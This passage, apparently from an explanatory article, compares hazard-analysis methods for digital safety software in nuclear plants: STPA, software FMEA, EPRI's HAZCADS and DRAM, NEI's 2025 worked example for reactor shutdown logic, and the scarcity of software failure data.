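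EPRI has compared more methods than anyone else discussed here. It presented six approaches to hazard analysis in September 2013. The NRC's record of a later meeting describes a comparison of their strengths, and Shorthill and colleagues report that EPRI's 2013 study also covered their weaknesses. In follow-up work, EPRI and Sandia judged methods by criteria such as whether analysts could use them to identify failures peculiar to digital equipment and rank the risks. STPA and fault trees both did well, but no method met every criterion, and this led to HAZCADS. EPRI's work is a reasonable basis for choosing methods that complement each other, but it does not show how many real faults each would find.

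### Working above the code

Chen and colleagues present STPA as an answer to the problems of detailed SFMEA, and it does avoid them. An analyst can list the unsafe actions for the tank's valve without seeing any vendor code, tracing 200 variables or knowing that `total` exists, and the list doesn't get longer as the program grows.

But like a row in a functional SFMEA, the STPA entry "does not close the valve above 90 per cent" would be the same even if the program had no faults. It identifies an unsafe behaviour but doesn't show whether the program can behave that way. STPA is therefore an alternative to functional SFMEA, but it can replace detailed SFMEA only if engineers no longer need to know what is wrong inside the program.

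The last step of STPA is a search for causes, which an analyst can continue into the code, but the analyst then faces the same interdependent variables and missing source code as before. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that the value of this step depends largely on the team's knowledge and skill. In the APR1400 study, the search ended with possible causes such as an output that the program never sets, a badly chosen alarm limit or an incorrect model of the process. Almost any program might contain mistakes like these, and the study does not show that the program it examined contains them.

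An unsafe control action is most useful when turned into a testable requirement. For the tank, the program must order the valve closed soon after the true level passes 90 per cent, whatever value `level` has. The frozen-`level` test would show that the program violates this requirement, and a programmer could then look for the reason. This takes much less work than tracing every variable, but the tester has to think of freezing `level`.

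NRC staff have also favoured STPA for some purposes. The NRC's *Draft Research Information Letter 1101* (2014) describes FMEA and fault trees as "rendered ineffective when the causes are systemic and pervasive", meaning weaknesses in the engineering that run through a whole system. Another NRC document says STPA is potentially more effective for such hazards. The draft letter drew on published work and expert opinion, but "ineffective" seems too strong, since SFMEA helped Lutz and Woodhouse find unresolved issues in spacecraft requirements. Still, favouring STPA makes sense for mistakes in requirements, where the danger often lies in a context that nobody considered.

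### Current nuclear practice

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, wants plants to be able to use HAZCADS when they apply to install digital safety systems. It has asked the NRC to review and endorse guidance on common cause failures that relies on the method. To support the review, NEI prepared a worked example in 2025, a hypothetical application to replace the logic that shuts down a reactor.

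The new system gives only one command, the automatic shutdown, so the analysis has four unsafe control actions: the command is missing, unnecessary, late or too short. The unnecessary shutdown falls outside the regulatory review because it would not damage the core. For the other three, the analysts assume that both divisions fail together and ask how much this would matter. With no automatic shutdown, they estimate a core damage frequency of 0.00019 a year, which puts the system in the strictest category.

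They then use a companion method from EPRI, the Digital Reliability Analysis Methodology (DRAM), to list possible causes and score the protection against each one. One cause is an overheated equipment cabinet, and the protections are a temperature rating with a calculated margin, a fan, and regular inspections. Another is an operator who bypasses a division when the plant needs it, and the protection is to block a second bypass while one is already in force.

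A third cause is "inadequate control logic", which would cover any fault in the program. For this cause, the analysts list 36 measures for developing and testing software, none of which involves tracing a wrong value through the code. Programmers keep modules small, check that values are plausible and trace the design back to the requirements. Testers exercise every statement and branch, and run the software against a simulation of the plant.

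These measures might well have exposed line 9 of the tank program, because a reviewer tracing the design back to the requirements would have noticed that none called for it. They would be less reliable against the fault in `total`, because `total` implements a legitimate requirement and works correctly until something disturbs the memory. The example therefore deals with low-level faults by making them less likely. This is defensible when nobody can list them all, but the regulator has to trust the development process, because the hazard analysis does not show which faults remain.

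The industry is still revising these methods. A list from EPRI (2026) shows new editions of both HAZCADS and DRAM, published in November 2025.

Neither method solves the shortage of data on software failures. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reviewed 1,580 reports that American plants sent to the NRC from 2016 to 2023. Only 43 concerned failures of digital systems, 20 of them related to software. Digital failures rose from 1.4 per cent of reports in 2016 to 5.6 per cent in 2023, and caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns over the period.

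In a larger industry database, Liu and colleagues found 636 probable digital failures since 1997, including 178 that involved software. But neither source consistently records how many devices were in use, for how long, or how often the plant called on them, so nobody can convert the failure counts into failure rates. Liu and colleagues concluded that the data are not yet good enough for routine reliability estimates, so an analyst who puts an unsafe software action into a fault tree still has no sound probability to assign to it.

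They also recommend modelling two kinds of common cause failure separately. In one, redundant digital components fail together, as in the RESHA studies. In the other, a single digital failure disrupts several plant systems or misleads the operators, and analysts should draw that dependency explicitly in the tree. To do so, analysts need to know what caused past failures, but the cause is unknown for 61 per cent of the software-related events in the industry database.
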